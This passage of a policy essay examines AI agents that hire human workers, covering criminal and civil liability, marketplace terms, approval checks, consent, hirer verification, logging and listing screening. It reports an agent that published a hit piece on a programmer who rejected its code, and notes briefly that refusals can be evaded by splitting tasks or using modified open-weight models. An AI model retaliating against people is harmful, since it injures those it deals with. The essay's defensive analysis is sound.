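The gap in criminal liability appears when the user never intended the harm. Serious crimes usually require intent or recklessness, which software can't legally have, so according to Krook, nobody can be convicted of one if the user, the developer and the worker all lacked both. Agents sometimes act against people without being told to. Krook gives the example of an agent that wrote and published a "personalized hit piece" on a programmer who had rejected its code.

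Krook would close the gap partly with strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of intent, for users and workers who ignore commonly known risks. This seems wrong to me for workers. They know the least, and a worker who photographs a shopfront for $10 can't investigate the customer. Strict liability makes more sense for users, who chose to let software hire strangers, and for the companies that profit from it.

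The gap is also narrower in civil law, where a victim seeking compensation needn't prove intent. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim must still prove the rest of the claim, including that somebody was careless.

When an AI agent hires someone, American contract law also gives a clearer answer about who the other party is than JURIST's commentator suggests. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which a person can make a contract with an "electronic agent". Its official commentary treats the program as a tool of whoever uses it, so a worker whom an agent fails to pay can sue the agent's user, if he can find out who that is.

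Marketplaces have mostly tried to avoid responsibility for these arrangements. Amazon Mechanical Turk, which has matched people with small online tasks since 2005, makes users responsible for any automation they use (*Acceptable Use Policy*). Its *Participation Agreement* adds that Amazon has no control over the safety or legality of the tasks and isn't responsible for screening the people who post them. These are company terms, not law, and they suit desk work better than errands at a stranger's address.

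### Which checks are worth the trouble

People use agents to avoid being asked things, so every check reduces the benefit. If Ana has to approve each message to Ben, she may as well write the messages herself. Too many requests can also make approval meaningless, because someone who has tapped "yes" forty times that day will probably tap it again without reading. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) discusses Magentic-UI, a research prototype in which a person approves an agent's risky actions, and notes that the prototype's evaluations don't show whether such supervision still works over long periods or with many tasks.

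That is a reason to reserve confirmation for the few steps that a user can't undo. I would start with the moment when a stranger learns where a person lives or will be at a certain time. For the bicycle, the agent would ask Ana one question, showing her the address, the appointment and Ben's messages, and offering a public place as the alternative. Answering would take her perhaps twenty seconds. The same question would have protected David in Barcelona, and a similar one before publication would have spared Luo his profile.

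When an agent arranges for two people to meet, it can also easily ask the other person for consent. Known and Ditto ask both people, even though they advertise convenience, and Known says that both agree to half of the dates it proposes. To make that consent meaningful, an agent should identify itself as software in its first message. Some jurisdictions already have disclosure laws. Since 2019, California has banned the use of a bot that hides its artificial identity to deceive someone into a sale of goods or services, which might cover an agent that hires a worker but not one that arranges a date. The EU's AI Act has a broader rule, starting in August 2026, that requires developers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one.

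People who aren't party to the arrangement are harder to protect, such as the person in San Francisco whom a worker was supposed to find. A marketplace could refuse any errand that involves locating, watching or approaching a named private individual who hasn't agreed to it. It would need exceptions for surprise flower deliveries, and perhaps for a son who wants someone to knock on his mother's door. Staff could review those few cases by hand.

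I think the most useful rule for marketplaces would be to require each agent to have a named human principal, meaning a verified person or company answerable for what the agent does. At present, mostly workers have to prove their identity. Nearly a third of the listings in YeckehZaare's sample required workers to prove who they were, and RentAHuman's homepage advises hirers to check a worker's verification, but workers couldn't rely on the label showing whether the hirer was human. A marketplace could verify the hirer's identity once and show workers that it had done so without publishing the name, which it would give to the police or a court when needed. Verification would take an honest user a few minutes, and although a dishonest one could use somebody else's identity, that is more trouble than opening an anonymous account.

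Logs don't prevent harm by themselves, but they could help investigators connect separate errands to the purpose behind them. The agent software would have to keep the user's original instruction and attach the same reference number to every message, payment and listing that followed from it. An investigator who started with one worker's errand could then find the others. Without a shared number, each company would have only a few records, which would look innocent on their own. Such a log would record much of a person's life, so to protect privacy it would make sense to keep it on the user's side and require a court order to open it.

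Screening the listings catches careless abuse. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that look for signs such as requests to create accounts in bulk or to move the conversation to another app. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and by the researchers' own judgment only one was flagged wrongly. That result overstates how well the rules work, because they wrote the rules after labelling the same listings. The paper's counts of abusive listings are also inconsistent. They acknowledge that a careful poster could rephrase a request to get past the rules. An errand that is harmless in isolation would pass any screen that reads one listing at a time. The marketplace could do somewhat better by examining everything an account has posted in a month, though a user could spread the errands over several marketplaces.

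The model is usually in a better position to refuse than the people it hires, because it has access to the whole goal when it divides up the work. The provider can train it to decline, as some developers have done with scams. This fails if the user splits the task before giving it to the agent, or runs an open-weight model modified to refuse nothing. Someone running such a model can also switch off every confirmation and delete the logs. The agent therefore can't contain all the checks that protect other people, and the marketplace has to verify who is hiring before it sends anyone to an address.
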